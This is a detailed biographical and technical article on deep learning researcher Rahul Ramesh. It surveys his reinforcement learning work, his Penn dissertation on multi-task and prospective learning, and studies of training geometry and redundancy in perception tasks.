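# Rahul Ramesh: Career and Research in Deep Learning

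## Education, collaborators and present position

Rahul Ramesh is a deep learning researcher who studied at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and then at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn), where he received his doctorate in 2025. His supervisor was Pratik Chaudhari, who runs a research group in learning and robotics at Penn. Deep learning uses deep networks, which are long chains of simple calculations whose numerical settings, called weights, a computer adjusts until the outputs match a set of examples. Most of Ramesh's work concerns how networks can best learn many different things. In a smaller group of papers, he and others studied how transformers, the networks behind large language models, combine abilities they learned separately. His alumni page at Penn's robotics laboratory, the GRASP Lab, now lists him as a software engineer at Waymo, the driverless-car company.

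### Tasks, representations and generalization

In deep learning, a task is a prediction problem defined by a distribution of inputs and the correct output for each. Naming the object in a photograph and estimating how far away each part of the scene is are different tasks, even when the photographs are the same. For either task, a network converts the photograph into a representation, which is an internal description in numbers, and a final, usually very simple layer computes the prediction from it. In his dissertation, *The Principles of Learning on Multiple Tasks*, Ramesh (2025) writes the model as g ∘ f, where f produces the representation and g the prediction. A network that learns several tasks together typically uses the same f for all of them and a separate g for each.

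Ramesh uses arithmetic to illustrate why the choice of f matters. Binary notation makes it trivial to divide a whole number by a power of two. For multiplication, it may be easier to describe each number by its remainders after division by a few fixed divisors, because the remainders can be multiplied separately. Neither notation is best for every calculation, and he expects the same to be true of networks.

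Generalization is accuracy on data outside the training set. Ramesh starts from a classical guarantee by the statistician Vladimir Vapnik. Take a model h that gets a share e_S(h) of its m training examples wrong, and call e_P(h) the share it would get wrong over the whole distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

e_P(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ε, provided that m is of the order of (D − log δ) / ε².

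Here D, the VC-dimension, measures how flexible the chosen family of models is. Halving the permitted gap ε takes about four times as many examples, and a more flexible family needs even more. The guarantee covers independent examples from one fixed distribution. Ramesh studies cases where that condition fails, with several distributions at once or one that changes over time. He is also blunt that such theory can prescribe little in practice, writing that the bounds are "often vacuous", or too loose to rule anything out.

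### Madras

Ramesh's earliest papers list his affiliation as the computer science department at Madras. Three of them, all written with Balaraman Ravindran of the same institute, are about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward.

The earliest of the three, *Learning to Factor Policies and Action-Value Functions* (Sharma, Ramesh and colleagues, 2017), deals with Atari video games. The games allow eighteen actions, and earlier programs had treated each as a single unit. Sharma, Ramesh and colleagues split them along three dimensions: left, right or neither; up, down or neither; and fire or not. Their network scores each dimension separately and adds the scores, so a reward for moving diagonally up and left also changes the agent's estimates of "up" and "left". They built this into two standard learning algorithms. One improved on its original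 version in 9 of 14 games and the other in 9 of 13. The average gain was decent but not large, and came from three training runs per game. They had also chosen addition over five other ways of combining the scores based on results from one game, *Alien*.

With Mitesh Khapra, also at Madras, Ramesh worked on answering questions about charts. In *FigureNet*, Reddy, Ramesh and colleagues (2018) divided the task between two modules. One identifies the colour of each bar or pie slice in order, and the other ranks them by size. A further network combines their outputs with the question and answers yes or no. On bar and pie charts from FigureQA, a collection of more than a million questions about computer-drawn figures, the model beat the best earlier design by about 7 percent, with less than a tenth of the training time. However, the team first trained each module on the annotations that come with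 the charts, and the charts are easy to parse, with at most ten bars or slices and a fixed palette of a hundred colours.

Successor Options, the best example of this early work, was Ramesh's degree project, which he describes as the work of his fifth year in a dual-degree programme in *Successor Options*, an article for a student series on undergraduate research. The paper appeared at IJCAI, a general artificial intelligence conference, in 2019. The preprint lists Manan Tomar first, while Ramesh's entry in dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists Ramesh first.

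*Successor Options* (Tomar, Ramesh and Ravindran, 2019) presents a way for an agent to discover reusable skills, or "options", each made up of a way of acting and a rule for when to stop. Earlier methods mostly looked for skills that lead to bottlenecks, such as the doorway between two rooms, while Successor Options looks for skills that lead to landmarks, places in the middle of a well-connected region from which the rest of the region is easy to reach. The agent begins by wandering at random. For every state s it learns a vector ψ_s, whose entry ψ_s(s′) is the expected number of later visits to s′, with a visit t steps ahead counting as γ^t, for a γ just below one. States in the same room end up with similar vectors. A clustering algorithm then sorts the vectors into as many groups as the researchers want skills, and the state nearest the centre of each group becomes a goal g. At each step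 the agent receives the reward ψ_g(s_{t+1}) − ψ_g(s_t), which is positive whenever it moves to a state that a walk from g would visit more often, and so guides it towards g. The researchers tested the method in four grid mazes, on 500 random pairs of start and finish. A version that explored longer around the larger groups learned best in all four, ahead of an agent without skills and of Eigen-options, another method for discovering skills. On a simulated robot arm they showed only that the method yields a varied set of movements, and they left such hard control problems to future work.

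Methods that discover skills tend to produce too many of them. In *Option Encoder*, Manoharan, Ramesh and Ravindran (2019) compressed fifty skills into five by training a network to reconstruct each original skill as a weighted average of the five. Across a hundred goals in each of three mazes, an agent with the five compressed skills did better than an agent with all fifty. Compressing the full set to ten also worked better than selecting the top ten originals, so the skills left out by selection contained something useful.

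This last paper also documents Ramesh's move from Madras to Penn, listing him at Penn but noting that he did most of the work at Madras. It came out as a preprint in September 2019 and at a conference in 2020. His GitHub profile includes the code for Successor Options and three of the Penn projects.

### The doctorate at Penn

Ramesh received a master's degree in robotics from Penn in 2024 and a doctorate in computer and information science in 2025. The dissertation committee included René Vidal, a professor of electrical and systems engineering and of radiology; the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian; and Joshua Vogelstein, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins University.

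The dissertation asks how to train representations for many different tasks, and what it is about the tasks networks can learn that lets one shared representation serve so many of them. Both questions arise from the usual practice of training a single network to minimize its average error over all the data, with the same weights for every task. Ramesh traces this practice to work by Rich Caruana in 1997 and calls it "embarrassingly simple". He thinks it cannot be the best policy, because dissimilar tasks that share weights can make each other worse. Yet it works very well, and anyone who argues against it has to explain why.

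In the half of his dissertation on training, Ramesh proposes replacing a single large network with a collection of smaller ones, each trained on related tasks, an approach he and Chaudhari named Model Zoo. He also sets out a framework called prospective learning, for data whose distribution keeps changing. This half includes theorems and algorithms. The other half, on why sharing across tasks works, is more tentative. He and his co-authors measured what ordinary tasks have in common and found, among other things, that widely different parts of an image each carry enough information to predict much of the answer. Ramesh presents these results as a step towards a theory of typical tasks, and says that no existing mathematical theory explains them.

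### The transformer papers

A transformer reads text as a sequence of small units, called tokens, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers carry information between positions in the sequence, and its feed-forward layers process each position separately. Ramesh's first paper on transformers, written with Lubana and other colleagues, came out as a preprint in November 2023 under the title *How Capable Can a Transformer Become?*, and they later renamed it *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*. They asked whether a transformer that has learned several simple functions can also apply them one after another, in combinations absent from its training data. Two more papers followed in 2024.

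The dates in dblp and the list of papers in the dissertation suggest that this was not a change of field.

| First public version | Learning on many tasks (in the dissertation) | Transformers (outside the dissertation) |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | Model Zoo | |
| February 2022 | What to aim for when training without labels | |
| August 2022 | When data from another distribution helps or hurts | |
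| October 2022 | The geometry of the space of tasks | |
| May 2023 | Different networks follow similar paths in training | |
| 2023 | Prospective learning, the proposal | |
| November 2023 | | Combining learned functions |
| February 2024 | | Reasoning step by step on graphs |
| July 2024 | How many parts of an input suffice for a task | |
| October 2024 | | Editing what a trained model knows |
| November 2024 | Prospective learning, the theory | |
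| August 2025 | Networks that fill in hidden parts of an image | |

Three of the nine papers behind the dissertation appeared after Ramesh had begun to publish on transformers. In the dissertation, he lists the transformer papers as written during the doctorate but not included in the thesis. He wrote them with other collaborators, in parallel with his work on tasks.

### Collaborators

Chaudhari is an author of all nine papers in the dissertation but none of the transformer papers. His group draws on learning theory, information theory and physics, and several of its members contributed substantially to the work. Yansong Gao, then a doctoral student in applied mathematics, was joint first author of the study on training without labels. Jialin Mao, from the same programme, led the study on training paths. Anthony Bisulco was joint first author of two later papers, one on which parts of an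 input suffice for a task and the other on filling in hidden parts of images.

Ramesh's work with Johns Hopkins researchers concerns data that differ from the data a model will be used on later. He wrote three papers with Vogelstein and Ashwin De Silva, a doctoral student advised by Vogelstein, Chaudhari and the statistician Carey Priebe: the study of data from another distribution and both papers on prospective learning. De Silva is first author of all three, and the dissertation marks him and Ramesh as equal contributors. The 2023 proposal for prospective learning has more than forty authors.

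The physicists James Sethna and Mark Transtrum co-wrote the two papers that describe learning geometrically. Both papers describe training as a path through a space of possible predictions and examine how close the paths for different tasks and networks are to each other. Balasubramanian served on the committee and also co-wrote the study of which parts of an input suffice. That study covers hearing as well as vision.

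Ramesh wrote the three transformer papers with a different group of collaborators. The first paper lists Ekdeep Singh Lubana at Harvard's Center for Brain Science and the University of Michigan, and Hidenori Tanaka at the same Harvard centre and NTT Research. Mikail Khona was in physics at MIT, and Robert Dick was in electrical engineering and computer science at Michigan. Lubana, Tanaka and Khona co-wrote all three papers, and Dick co-wrote the first two. Ramesh led only the paper on combining functions. Khona is first author of the paper on graphs, and Kento Nishi is first author of the paper on editing.

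Ramesh and colleagues trained small transformers on synthetic tasks, whose rules the researchers set themselves, whereas the Penn papers on vision mostly use real images. An outsider can seldom tell whether a commercial language model worked out a correct answer or had something similar in its training text. With a synthetic task, the researchers know exactly what the model was trained on. However, a result about strings of arbitrary symbols may not apply to a model trained on ordinary language.

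### Present position

Several researchers share Ramesh's name, and one entry in his dblp list, a 2015 paper on Facebook promotions for online courses, may not be his. Its only other author, Deepak Gupta, appears nowhere else on the list, and nothing connects the paper to the Ramesh who studied in Madras. As of December 2025, the most recent paper on the list is the August 2025 study of networks that fill in hidden parts of images. Ramesh wrote it with Bisulco, Randall Balestriero and Chaudhari, and GRASP Lab lists it under ICCV, a computer vision conference. The lab's page lists his job at Waymo without a team or starting date.

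## Training networks on many tasks and on changing data

Ramesh argues that no single notation suits every calculation with whole numbers. By the same reasoning, a network that uses one representation for every task will probably perform badly on some of them. In *Model Zoo*, Ramesh and Chaudhari (2021) worked out when this can happen and designed a training method to avoid it.

### Task competition

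The usual argument for sharing a network between tasks draws on a theorem Jonathan Baxter published in 2000. According to the theorem, under very general conditions, training several tasks together never increases the number of examples each task needs for a given average accuracy. This guarantee is only for the average, so one task may get worse while the others improve.

How a task fares depends on how closely the others resemble it. Ramesh and Chaudhari measure this with the transfer exponent ρ, a number they take from Steve Hanneke and Samory Kpotufe. Write e_j(h) for the error of model h on task j. The excess risk E_i(h) is the amount by which h's error on task i exceeds the lowest error that any model in the chosen family can reach there, and h*_i is the model that reaches it. Task i is ρ-related to task j if, for every h and some constant c of at least one,

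e_j(h) − e_j(h*_i) ≤ c · E_i(h)^(1/ρ).

A model that is nearly optimal on task i is then almost as good on task j as h*_i, or better. If c = 1 and the model's excess risk on task i is 1 percent, its error on task j can exceed that of h*_i by at most 1 percentage point when ρ = 1, and by up to 10 points when ρ = 2. The relation need not be symmetric, so task i may help task j more than task j helps task i. In his dissertation, Ramesh restates the definition for representations alone, which fits the common practice of giving each task its own final layer.

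The theorem on task competition concerns one task trained together with the tasks most closely related to it, k tasks in all. It bounds the task's excess risk by a sum of two parts. The first is the average excess risk that the k tasks' own best models would have on the task of interest, and it grows as more distant tasks join. The second shrinks as the total number of examples grows, but more slowly if the least related task in the group has a large ρ. The best group balances the two parts, somewhere between training alone and training with every task, and it can differ from task to task. A more flexible family of networks lowers the first part, because one model can fit two unlike tasks more easily, but it raises the second, so the problem remains.

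This is an upper bound, so it shows that sharing can hurt but doesn't prove that it will. Ramesh and Chaudhari tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes, which are divided into twenty groups such as insects or household furniture. They treated each group as a task and trained a network from scratch for each number of tasks. According to the dissertation, accuracy on large carnivores was 75.2 percent with twelve tasks and 73.1 percent with both thirteen and all twenty. When they trained the tasks in pairs, the tasks in most pairs helped each other, but food containers did best alone, and aquatic mammals made most other tasks worse.

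### Model Zoo

Model Zoo is a method for continual learning, in which tasks arrive one after another and the learner has to stay accurate on the earlier ones. In each round, it trains one new small network on the newest task and up to four earlier ones, then never changes that network again. To make a prediction for a task, it averages the outputs of all the networks trained on that task.

The algorithm picks the earlier tasks at random, and the probability of picking task i is proportional to

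exp(average loss of the whole collection on task i).

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the collection assigns to the correct answer. If one task's loss is 1 higher than another's, the algorithm is about 2.7 times as likely to pick the task with the higher loss. Ramesh and Chaudhari adapted this way of picking tasks from AdaBoost, an older method that builds a collection of weak models, training each one with more weight on the examples that earlier models got wrong.

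The theorem recommends training a task with the tasks most closely related to it, but the algorithm selects the tasks on which the model is doing badly. Ramesh and Chaudhari accept this mismatch because measuring ρ for every pair would be about as hard as training on all the tasks, and a continual learner does not have all the tasks in advance. Ramesh adds that if two tasks resemble each other but no other tasks, both will keep a high loss, so the algorithm will probably soon train them together. This is plausible, but the results are the main evidence for the rule.

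Ramesh and Chaudhari included a baseline, Isolated, which trains a separate network on each task alone. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, after the last of twenty tasks. Split-CIFAR100 and Split-miniImagenet are both collections of photographs divided into tasks by class.

| Method | Passes over the data | Split-CIFAR100 | Split-miniImagenet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best comparable earlier method | one | 66.1 | 64.0 |
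| Isolated, small networks | one | 71.6 | 65.8 |
| Model Zoo, small networks | one | 73.7 | 81.1 |
| Best comparable earlier method | many | 80.0 | no result |
| Isolated | many | 91.9 | 86.3 |
| Model Zoo | many | 95.0 | 96.8 |
| One network trained on all tasks at once | many | 95.4 | 90.8 |

Ramesh and Chaudhari report a gain of 30 percent on Split-miniImagenet, but this compares Model Zoo after many passes over the data with earlier methods that had only one. With one pass each, Model Zoo still led by 17 points. It also beat a single network with access to every task from the start by 6 points, although researchers usually treat such a network as the ceiling for continual learning. Averaging many networks does not account for the gain, since a very large ensemble of isolated networks reached only 67.3 percent on Split-miniImagenet in a one-pass test.

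The isolated baseline does no continual learning, yet it beat most of the published methods. It cannot forget earlier tasks because each task has its own network, whereas several of the published methods lost 6 points or more on earlier tasks by the end. The baseline's advantage depends on the setting. With one pass over the data, the small isolated networks led by 5 points on one benchmark and 2 on the other, but the larger ones were badly undertrained and reached only 50.4 percent on Split-CIFAR100. Three other popular benchmarks, all based on handwritten digits, were of little use because isolated networks already scored 98 percent or more on them.

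Model Zoo needs to know which task each example belongs to, both in training and in use, and it works best if it can store all the old data. On Split-miniImagenet, Model Zoo with small networks reached 94.3 percent with all the old data and 84.6 percent with a tenth of it, while isolated networks, which store nothing, reached 82.5 percent. Most of the gain therefore came from the stored data. On Split-CIFAR100, Model Zoo with a tenth of the data did slightly worse than isolated networks. The exception was the version of CIFAR-100 with the twenty natural groups, where Model Zoo reached 77.2 percent with a tenth of the data and 73.7 percent with all of it.

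Later researchers disagree about how much these conditions matter. In 2025 Ramesh argued that researchers should study methods that use stored data, because they need it to combat forgetting, and that any new method should have to beat the isolated baseline. He also said that Model Zoo does not cover problems where the task is unknown. In *Prospective Learning in Retrospect*, Bai, Shuai and colleagues (2025), who include several of Ramesh's co-authors but not Ramesh, dropped both conditions. Their learners get no task labels and no signal when a task changes. In one experiment on artificial data, a network also saw each example only once and stored none. It reached the same accuracy as a network with stored data, but needed nearly ten times as many examples.

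*Deep Reference Priors* (Gao, Ramesh and Chaudhari, 2022) starts from a reference prior, a way of weighting the possible models before training so that the data can influence the result as much as possible. Such a prior favours simple models when examples are scarce. According to Ramesh, this principle leads to a collection of models much like Model Zoo, even when the prior is computed from unlabeled data.

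### Out-of-distribution data

Model Zoo can keep dissimilar tasks apart because the task each example belongs to is known. Often it is not known, and a dataset meant for one task also contains out-of-distribution examples. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2022) found in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that a small amount of such data can improve accuracy on the target task while a larger amount of the same data makes it worse. One would instead expect out-of-distribution data to help if it is similar to the target data and to hurt if it is not.

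Their simplest example has two classes of numbers, one centred on −5 and the other on 5, both with a standard deviation of 10. The learner estimates the centre of each class and places a threshold halfway between them. It has n = 100 target examples and m foreign examples, in which both classes are shifted up by Δ = 1.6. The best threshold for the target is 0, and the foreign data moves the learner's threshold by mΔ/(n + m) on average, which is the bias. The threshold's variance across samples is 100/(n + m), so adding either kind of data reduces it. Their formula gives the following values.

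| Foreign examples | Squared bias | Variance | Sum | Error on the target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 30.94% |
| 28 | 0.12 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 30.93% |
| 200 | 1.14 | 0.33 | 1.47 | 30.98% |

At first the variance falls faster than the bias grows, but later the bias grows faster. The example proves that the effect exists, though an improvement of 0.01 percentage points has no practical value.

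De Silva and colleagues then looked for the effect in image recognition, mostly with about 100 target images. In one test, the network had to tell birds from cats, and the foreign data were rotated pictures of birds and cats. Slightly rotated pictures helped, especially in larger numbers. Large numbers of pictures rotated by 60 or 135 degrees did more harm than small numbers. Sketches had a similar effect on a network learning to recognize photographs. But when the target was CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs, adding pictures from the larger ImageNet collection kept helping, although less than adding the same number of CIFAR-10 pictures would have. The initial improvement also faded or disappeared as the number of target examples grew, since a learner with plenty of good data has little variance left to reduce.

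If the learner knows which examples are foreign, it can weight the two groups separately and minimize

α · (average loss on target data) + (1 − α) · (average loss on foreign data).

Ordinary training on the mixture amounts to setting α to n/(n + m), so with 100 target and 2,000 foreign examples the target data gets a weight of less than 5 percent. To choose a better α, De Silva and colleagues use a bound that Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on the target task is at most

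(lowest possible error) + 4 · √(α²/n + (1 − α)²/m) · √(V − log δ) + 2(1 − α) · d.

V measures the flexibility of the model family and d the distance between the two distributions. The middle term stands for variance and the last for bias. With enough target data or a large enough d, the bound is lowest at α = 1, which means ignoring the foreign data. Otherwise, some weight on the foreign data helps. In the image experiments, the best α was close to 1 but never exactly 1, and at that value the foreign data no longer did any harm. The bound is less useful for explaining ordinary training on the mixture, where it is far too loose and does not predict the initial improvement.

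De Silva and colleagues call this a proof of concept because it requires knowing which examples are foreign and having a separate set of clean target examples for choosing α. When the foreign examples were not identified, the usual remedies of varying the images during training and pretraining the network each lowered the overall error, but the error still rose as foreign data accumulated. The same happened when the researchers tuned the training settings on clean target data. Ramesh nevertheless remarks, without giving evidence, that almost every large model in use relies on ideas like these, either by dividing the model into specialized parts or by reweighting tasks during later training.

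### Prospective learning

Model Zoo and the weighted objective both assume a fixed number of tasks that stay the same. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Learning*, drop that assumption and let every example come from its own distribution, which may also depend on earlier examples. At each time t, the learner uses the data so far to choose a whole sequence of predictors h = (h_1, h_2, …), one for each moment. It can choose again when more data arrives, but the prospective risk at time t concerns only the sequence chosen at t. This risk is the average loss that the learner can expect from that sequence over the entire future, given the data so far:

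R_t(h) = E[ limsup (1/τ) · Σ ℓ(s, h_s(x_s), y_s) | data up to time t ].

The sum runs over the τ steps after t, τ goes to infinity, and the loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1. The definition uses a limsup because the running average may never converge, in which case the limsup is the highest value that the average keeps coming close to. The Bayes risk, R*_t, is the lowest risk that any learner could achieve with the same data.

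A simple example shows why the learner needs a sequence. The inputs are numbers between −2 and −1 or between 1 and 2. The correct label is the sign of the number in one task and the opposite sign in the other, and the tasks swap every 10 steps. If a learner ignores time and its rule is wrong for a share r of the inputs in the first task, the same rule is wrong for a share 1 − r in the second, because every label is reversed. The average error is therefore one half for any r, even with more data or a larger network.

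A learner that knows the time can get every answer right. De Silva and colleagues give the network sin(πt/i) and cos(πt/i) for i from 1 to 25, along with the input. The full cycle takes 20 steps, so sin(πt/10) is positive for one half of the cycle and negative for the other, and the network only has to learn to reverse its answer when the sign changes. When Bai and colleagues ran this version, a network given the time reached the best possible risk after about 250 examples. The network's error also fell to zero in the original experiment, where the tasks swapped every 20 steps.

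This training method is called prospective empirical risk minimization. It chooses the sequence of predictors with the lowest average loss on past data, where each predictor h_s is evaluated on the example from time s. The formal version uses the worst of several running averages to approximate the limsup. In practice, the method is ordinary training with time as an extra input.

De Silva and colleagues prove that the method works for any finite family of random processes that meets two conditions. First, the learner chooses from growing sets of sequences, and the best sequence in the set comes arbitrarily close to the Bayes risk. Second, the loss on past data becomes a reliable estimate of the long-run future loss for all sequences in the set at once. Then, for any ε and δ, there is a time after which the learner's risk is within ε of the Bayes risk with probability at least 1 − δ. The theorem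 gives no general bound on this time, but for data that repeats with a known period, the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to the period.

The change also has to be predictable. De Silva and colleagues tested a process that switches at random between two tasks, with a 90 percent chance of switching at each step. Far enough ahead, both tasks are equally likely, and a fixed predictor does as well as one that knows the time. In their experiments, this was true even when errors in the near future counted for more. Knowing the time helped a great deal when the pattern depended on it, for example when four image tasks took turns every 10 steps. Three existing methods for handling data that changes over time did far worse. On CIFAR-10, attaching the time to the image instead of adding it near the end of the network raised the error rate by almost 20 percentage points.

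De Silva and colleagues also tested whether large language models can learn prospectively. They described a random process to two small models, Llama-7B and Gemma-7B, showed them between 1 and 100 of its outcomes as zeros and ones, and asked for the 20 most likely next outcomes. The predictions did not improve with more data, even when the probability of a one never changed and the best answer was to repeat the more common digit. Because the models failed this case, in which time is irrelevant, their other failures are weak evidence of a specific difficulty with time. A version of ChatGPT solved this simplest case but not the two in which the timing or order of the outcomes mattered. The researchers say that the test does not settle the question, and it used models from 2024 or earlier, which are far weaker than current ones.

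A follow-up by Bai and colleagues, from July 2025, found that the method still works when examples arrive at irregular intervals. Boosted decision trees, which are collections of simple yes-or-no rules, learned faster than a neural network when they too received the time. A more serious limitation is that users have to know in advance roughly what kind of change to expect, because the encoding of time has to suit it. The original encoding uses sines and cosines, which suit data that moves in cycles. It worked well on the task that swaps every 10 steps, while a network that received powers of the time (t, t², t³ and so on) failed. But the network with powers of t did better on data that drifts steadily in one direction, so that every step brings a new task.

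## What ordinary perception tasks have in common

Although dissimilar tasks compete, a single shared network works well on many of them. To find out why, Ramesh and his co-authors compared the paths that networks follow during training and tested how much of an image or sound a network needs to predict well.

### Networks as points

Different networks are hard to compare by their weights. One may have 300,000 weights and another 44 million, with no correspondence between them. In *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2023) compared predictions instead. They gave each network the same images and recorded the probability it assigned to each class for each image. A network's full list of probabilities is one point in a space, and two networks with the same list are the same point, even if their internal workings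 differ. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, this space has 450,000 dimensions, nine for each image, because an image's ten probabilities sum to one.

Two points serve as landmarks. "Ignorance" gives all classes equal probability for every image, and "truth" gives the correct class a probability of one. Networks normally start near ignorance and move towards truth. The distance between networks u and v is

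d(u, v) = −(1/N) · Σ_n log Σ_c √(p_u^n(c) · p_v^n(c)),

where p_u^n(c) is the probability that u gives to class c for image n. If the networks agree on an image, the inner sum is one, its logarithm is zero, and the image adds nothing. With ten classes, ignorance is ½ log 10, or about 1.15, from truth. Many other distances level off in so many dimensions, so that almost any two networks seem equally far apart, but the logarithm prevents this.

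Networks also train at different speeds, so Mao and colleagues compare whole training paths at equal "progress". To measure a network's progress, they find the closest point to it on the shortest route from ignorance to truth. Progress is that point's position along the route, from 0 at ignorance to 1 at truth.

To draw the points, they start from the table of distances between all pairs, centre it and multiply it by −½. They then find its eigenvectors, which give each network one coordinate apiece, and its eigenvalues Λ_i, which measure how much each coordinate contributes. All the coordinates together reproduce the distances exactly. Some eigenvalues are negative, and differences along those coordinates reduce the distance, as time does in special relativity. The quality of a drawing that keeps only the k largest is its explained stress:

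1 − √(Σ_{i>k} Λ_i² / Σ_i Λ_i²).

### Hyper-ribbons

Mao and colleagues trained 2,296 configurations on CIFAR-10, varying the architecture, the training algorithm and its settings, the measures against overfitting, and the random starting weights. They recorded each network about 70 times during training, which gave 151,407 points. A smaller experiment on ImageNet, with three architectures, gave 792 points.

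| Predictions on | Explained stress, first 3 dimensions | First 50 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, training images | 84% | 96% |

The points form what the researchers call a hyper-ribbon. An ordinary ribbon is much longer than it is wide and much wider than it is thick. A hyper-ribbon continues this pattern through many more dimensions, each narrower than the last by a roughly constant factor.

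Architecture affected a network's path most, followed by the training algorithm. A large residual network (a common design for images) followed much the same path as a small one but went further along it with the same number of updates. Even networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the common path. None took the shortest path to truth, perhaps because networks learn easy images early and confusing ones late.

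These results are about predictions; the weights do not lie in a few dimensions, even for networks that differ only in their random initialization. In his research statement *An Information Geometric Understanding of Deep Learning*, Chaudhari takes the ribbon as proof that models with 3 to 50 parameters could reproduce the predictions of networks with millions of weights. The ribbon does not prove this, because he obtained the few coordinates from networks that were already trained, and nobody has shown how to train a model directly in those coordinates.

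Mao and colleagues proposed two causes for the ribbon. Ordinary data is "sloppy", meaning that it varies a great deal in a few directions and less and less in the rest, and nearly all networks start near ignorance. They tested both causes on artificial data. Ten dimensions captured 87 percent of the stress when networks started near ignorance, and 85 percent when they started from ten different places. This held for both sloppy data and data that varied equally in all directions, so sloppy data cannot be necessary for a ribbon. Sloppy data did, however, make networks from different starting points converge faster.

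*An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2025) later helped to explain this by analysing linear models, whose prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs. Each training step multiplies the error in direction i by 1 − αλ_i, where α is the step size and λ_i = exp(−(i − 1)c) is the amount of variation in that direction. If c = 1 and a step halves the error in the first direction, it removes less than 1 percent of the error in the fifth. All the models therefore learn the same few directions first.

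The number of dimensions depends on c, on the number of steps, and on the size of the correct weights relative to the starting weights. If the correct weights are much larger than the starting weights, the ribbon is narrow and c matters less, which fits the result on artificial data. Chaudhari's summary, that the ribbon emerges because the data is sloppy, leaves out the effect of the weights' relative size. The theory covers only linear models and a related family called kernel machines. But linear networks trained on CIFAR-10 trace a surface similar to that of deep networks, and coordinates computed from the linear networks alone represent the deep ones almost as well.

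### Paths for different tasks

All those networks learned to recognize the same classes. In *A Picture of the Space of Typical Learnable Tasks*, Ramesh, Mao and colleagues (2022) compared networks trained on different tasks. They made six tasks from ImageNet, including recognizing all thousand classes, a random 333 of them, and only the 118 dog classes. To make the networks comparable, they replaced each final layer with one that covers all thousand classes. The new layer scores each class by how closely the image's representation matches the average representation of that class. With five random starts per task, they obtained 2,430 points, including averages, and three dimensions captured 80 percent of the stress.

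Networks trained only on dogs made 63 percent as much progress on the whole of ImageNet as networks trained on all of it. Those trained on 333 random classes made 92 percent as much. Ramesh and colleagues conclude that diverse classes help a network generalize to new ones, though the random set had almost three times as many classes as the dog set. These percentages compare progress, not accuracy. The network's representation carries over to classes it never trained on, but the new final layer uses labelled images of those classes.

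The paths for different tasks run close together at first and separate later. The paths for related tasks stay together longer, in a pattern that partly matches WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. For example, the paths for dogs, birds and reptiles are closer to each other than to those for invertebrates. When the researchers retrained CIFAR-10 networks on just two classes, fully trained networks hardly moved, while those from early in training moved a long way.

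Networks can also learn without labels, for example by giving two altered copies of the same photograph similar representations. On CIFAR-10, Ramesh and colleagues found that two such methods, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, followed paths similar to that of ordinary training with labels. So did FixMatch, which used labels for 2,500 of the 50,000 images. Still, the distance between the SimCLR path and the ordinary one was about 20 times the spread among networks that differed only in their random start. A method that trains on a long series of small two-class tasks was a clearer exception, with a path about 40 times as long as the ordinary one.

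### Redundancy

The shared paths suggest that ordinary tasks have a common structure, but they do not show which parts of an image matter. In *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data*, Ramesh, Bisulco and colleagues (2024) investigated this by removing most of each image.

The researchers divided images in three ways. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a collection of images varies most and sorts them by their share of the variation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, but the first five directions account for 90 percent of the variation. The Fourier transform sorts by frequency, from gradual shading to fine detail. Wavelets also sort by scale, using patterns that each cover a small area. For each method, they cut the sorted list into bands, kept one band of every image and converted the result back to pixels. They then trained a new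 network on these images alone and tested it on images filtered in the same way.

| ImageNet frequency band | Separate frequencies, relative to the lowest band | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 1 | 73% |
| 15–30 | about 3 | 69% |
| 30–45 | about 5 | 65% |

Guessing would give 0.1 percent accuracy, and people cannot recognize the pictures in the highest of these bands. Chaudhari reports 65 percent accuracy for a band with 0.06 percent of the variation. But higher bands also contain more frequencies, as the table shows, and this probably helps the network. Principal components allow a fairer comparison because their bands are all the same size. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell across these bands to 20 percent in the last one, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The directions that vary least therefore contain some information about the answer, but much less than those that vary most.

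The pattern was similar for semantic segmentation (labelling every pixel by what it shows), depth estimation and optical flow (estimating how each part of a scene moves between frames). Many single bands gave low errors, and low frequencies did best, especially for optical flow. Random combinations of narrow bands with less than 20 percent of the total power also gave low errors. For depth and segmentation, this evidence is weaker than it appears, because all five combinations included a band centred at frequency 15 or below. For optical flow, five of the nine combinations had no band centred that low.

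The sound experiments used the songs of four bird species, macaque calls and spoken digits. A small network could distinguish pairs of sounds well above chance even without the slowest-changing features, which, according to an influential theory, identify a sound's source. Its accuracy fell gradually as it received faster-changing features.

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the bands contain the same information or different clues to the same answer. They split the information that two bands give about the label into redundant, unique and synergistic parts, where the synergistic part is available only from both bands together. They found much redundancy and synergy but little unique information outside the top bands. But their formula counts all the information the weaker band gives about the label as redundant, so that band has no unique information by definition, even if its clues are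 entirely different. The formula also assumes bell-shaped distributions, which class labels do not have. The accuracies of the separately trained networks are better evidence.

Ordinary networks make little use of this redundancy. When Ramesh and colleagues trained a network on complete ImageNet images and removed all frequencies below 30 at test time, its accuracy fell to 0.1 percent. Networks trained on the 30–45 band had reached 65 percent, so the remaining frequencies did contain useful information. Their explanation is that networks learn the directions with the most variation first and need a very large number of updates to use the rest. Some of the drop may have occurred because the filtered images were unfamiliar to the network.

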